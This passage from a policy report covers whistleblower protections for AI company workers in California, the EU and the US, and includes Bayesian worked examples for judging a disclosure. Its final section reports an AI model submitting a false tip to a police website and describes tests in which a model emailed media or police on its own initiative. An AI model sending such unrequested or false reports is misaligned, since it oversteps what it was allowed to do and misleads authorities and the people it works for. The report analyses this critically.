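| EU AI Office's reporting tool | Open since November 2025 | People with a work connection to AI providers | The Whistleblower Directive requires none |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Due to cover AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026 | Workers, contractors, shareholders and others | Yearly national figures, where available |
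| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Probably part of OSHA's totals |

#### California

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not give the same protection to someone who goes to a newspaper. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In court, employees benefit from the same contributing-factor test as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

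Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed which employees it protects. An engineer who builds a model but has no responsibility for safety risks may not qualify. The act preserves such employees' rights to report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. The gap matters most for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, since the general law concerns violations.

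From 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly information about the employee reports that the office has reviewed. This will be the first official count of AI disclosures, but it may not produce a substantiation rate. The act requires "anonymized and aggregated information" but doesn't require the number of reports that the office received, investigated or found to be true. The attorney general must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or a discloser's confidentiality, and if there are only a handful of reports, almost any detail could do so. The published information would also exclude reports that employees make only through their company's channel, because those go to the company's officers and directors.

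A useful report would give the number of claims received, the reasons any were screened out, and separate counts of those that investigators confirmed, disproved or left unresolved. The German reporting office publishes some of this without identifying individuals.

California may soon require more outside checks. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order in September 2026 asking state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside companies, and wider incident reporting, according to Moses. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, gives the state's next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. Until these steps become law, California's audits of AI developers remain voluntary. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on safety frameworks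 and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

#### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office opened its reporting tool at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can remain anonymous and still answer questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). These exchanges could prevent some of the failures common with anonymous reports to company hotlines.

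When the European Commission opened its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, EU law did not protect people from retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's statement that the Whistleblower Directive would cover such reports from August 2, 2026. Directives work through national laws, so a worker's protection may also depend on whether their country has updated its law to include the AI Act.

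The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on the same date, and on August 24 it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The office can therefore follow up a tip with questions that a company must answer, which few US officials can do. But the directive requires member states, not the Commission, to compile yearly statistics, so reports to the AI Office could go uncounted.

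#### The proposed US law

None of the 25 retaliation laws that OSHA enforces specifically protects workers who warn about AI. As introduced, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers would complain to the Labor Department and could move to federal court if the department took too long. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

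If it became law, its outcomes would probably appear alongside OSHA's other retaliation totals, which don't show how often the original warnings were right.

### Disclosures that an official body has resolved

Current and former employees of AI companies have made public warnings and filed complaints since at least 2024. No official body appears to have published a finding on whether an insider's disclosure about safety at a company that builds the most advanced models was correct.

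The count leaves out settlements, employment cases and problems that companies reported about themselves. It may also miss disclosures that officials have confirmed in private, because the SEC does not normally reveal the outcome of a tip, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law.

Zero cases are compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%, so the absence of confirmed disclosures is not evidence that AI disclosers are usually wrong. Even a few findings would leave a wide range:

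- If investigators confirmed 3 of 5 disclosures, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying confirmation rate would be about 15% to 95%.
- If they confirmed all 5, it would be about 48% to 100%.
- Estimating the rate to within about 10 percentage points would take roughly 100 findings.

Another method is to start with a borrowed estimate and update it as new cases come in. Someone might treat the 42% from nuclear power as equivalent to ten past cases, 4.2 of them true. If five AI disclosures then all proved correct, the new estimate would be 9.2 out of 15, or 61%. The choice of ten depends on how similar the two fields are judged to be. Someone who saw little similarity might choose two, which would give 83%.

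The first few findings would also be unrepresentative. Officials are likely to start by resolving the cases with the clearest documents or the most publicity, and claims that a test was skipped will probably reach a finding before claims that a test was poorly designed.

### A skipped test, step by step

Suppose an engineer at an AI company reports that the company released a model without an outside test of whether the model could help with biological weapons. The company's published framework requires the test, so skipping it would violate SB 53.

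A reasonable starting point is *p* = 0.42, one of the earlier estimates for reactor safety concerns. Reactor concerns are a fair comparison because many of them also allege that someone skipped a required check.

The engineer then produces a copy of the release checklist, on which the line for the outside test is blank. Suppose that half of the people making true claims of this kind could produce such a document, compared with one in ten of those making false claims. A false claim could come with a blank line if, for example, the engineer had an early copy or the testers recorded the result elsewhere. The document is therefore five times likelier if the claim is true, and the calculation is:

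- Odds before the document: 0.42 / 0.58 = 0.72
- Odds after it: 0.72 × 5 = 3.62
- Chance that the claim is true: 3.62 / (1 + 3.62) = 78%

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 similar claims, 42 are true, and 21 of those come with a document. Of the 58 false claims, about 6 come with one. So about 27 claims come with documents, and 21 of those are true.

A missing document also counts against a claim. Of the roughly 73 claims without one, 21 (29%) are true. An engineer who should easily have been able to copy the checklist, but offers no copy and no reason, is therefore less credible than the average discloser. If the company blocks copying, the missing document is much weaker evidence against the claim.

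The result depends on both the 42% figure and how strongly the document favors the claim. The table varies both, replacing 42% with 15% and 71%, two other values for reactor concerns under different assumptions about investigators.

| Starting estimate | Document twice as likely if true | Five times | Twenty times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 26% | 47% | 78% |
| 42% | 59% | 78% | 94% |
| 71% | 83% | 92% | 98% |

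A blank line on an undated copy might belong in the "twice" column, and a message from the outside laboratory confirming that it never received the model might belong in the last column. Good evidence narrows the disagreement between people who started with different estimates, which is a reason to obtain documents instead of arguing over the right base rate.

More evidence can move the estimate in either direction. If a second document from a separate source is also five times more likely to exist when the claim is true, the chance rises from 78% to 95%. An email that only repeats the checklist adds almost nothing. If the company responds with a test report that is ten times more likely to exist when the claim is false, the chance falls from 78% to 27%.

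Colleagues' silence makes little difference if few of them could see the checklist. At the earlier rates of 5% for true reports and 0.1% for false alarms, silence from three colleagues with access would lower the 78% to 76%. Silence from many more would lower it further, but the 42% might already reflect part of that reduction, since many nuclear workers with unsupported concerns also had silent colleagues.

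A 78% chance that the company skipped the test is enough to justify a request for its records. It also exceeds the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts, but it falls far short of the proof needed for a criminal conviction. The figure doesn't measure whether the model is dangerous. The model might be safe even if the company skipped the test, or it might be dangerous in a way that the test would have missed.

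### Reports sent by AI systems

AI systems can now send reports themselves. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, filling in a form to indicate that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

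The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it more than eleven weeks later, when Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records. The screening worked in this case, but the same filter could have stopped a true tip. A spam label doesn't mean that anyone investigated the tip and found it false.

The tip was a by-product of a badly controlled exercise, so it is not evidence of how accurate an AI system would be if it tried to report wrongdoing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests that come closer to that situation. In these simulations, users were committing serious wrongdoing and the model had been told to act boldly. It sometimes emailed the media or law enforcement. Anthropic warned that such action could misfire if someone gave the model incomplete or misleading information. The tests show that a model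 may report wrongdoing without being asked, but they were artificial and can't supply a rate of true reports.

Even a low error rate could produce many false reports, because one model can handle an enormous number of tasks. If a model sent a false report in one of every 100,000 tasks and performed 10 million tasks a day, agencies would receive 100 false reports daily. By comparison, the two people who sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in fiscal 2025 together averaged about 33 a day.

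Agencies also can't treat copies of a model as independent witnesses, because a document that misleads one copy will probably mislead most of the others. Penalties for lying and protection from retaliation are designed for people, and they don't give a model the same reasons to be careful or to report what it sees.

Agencies that publish substantiation rates should count reports from AI systems separately where they can identify them, since many weak ones would lower the overall rate even if human reports stayed just as accurate. A document that an AI system finds can still be good evidence, and investigators can check it as they would one from an employee.
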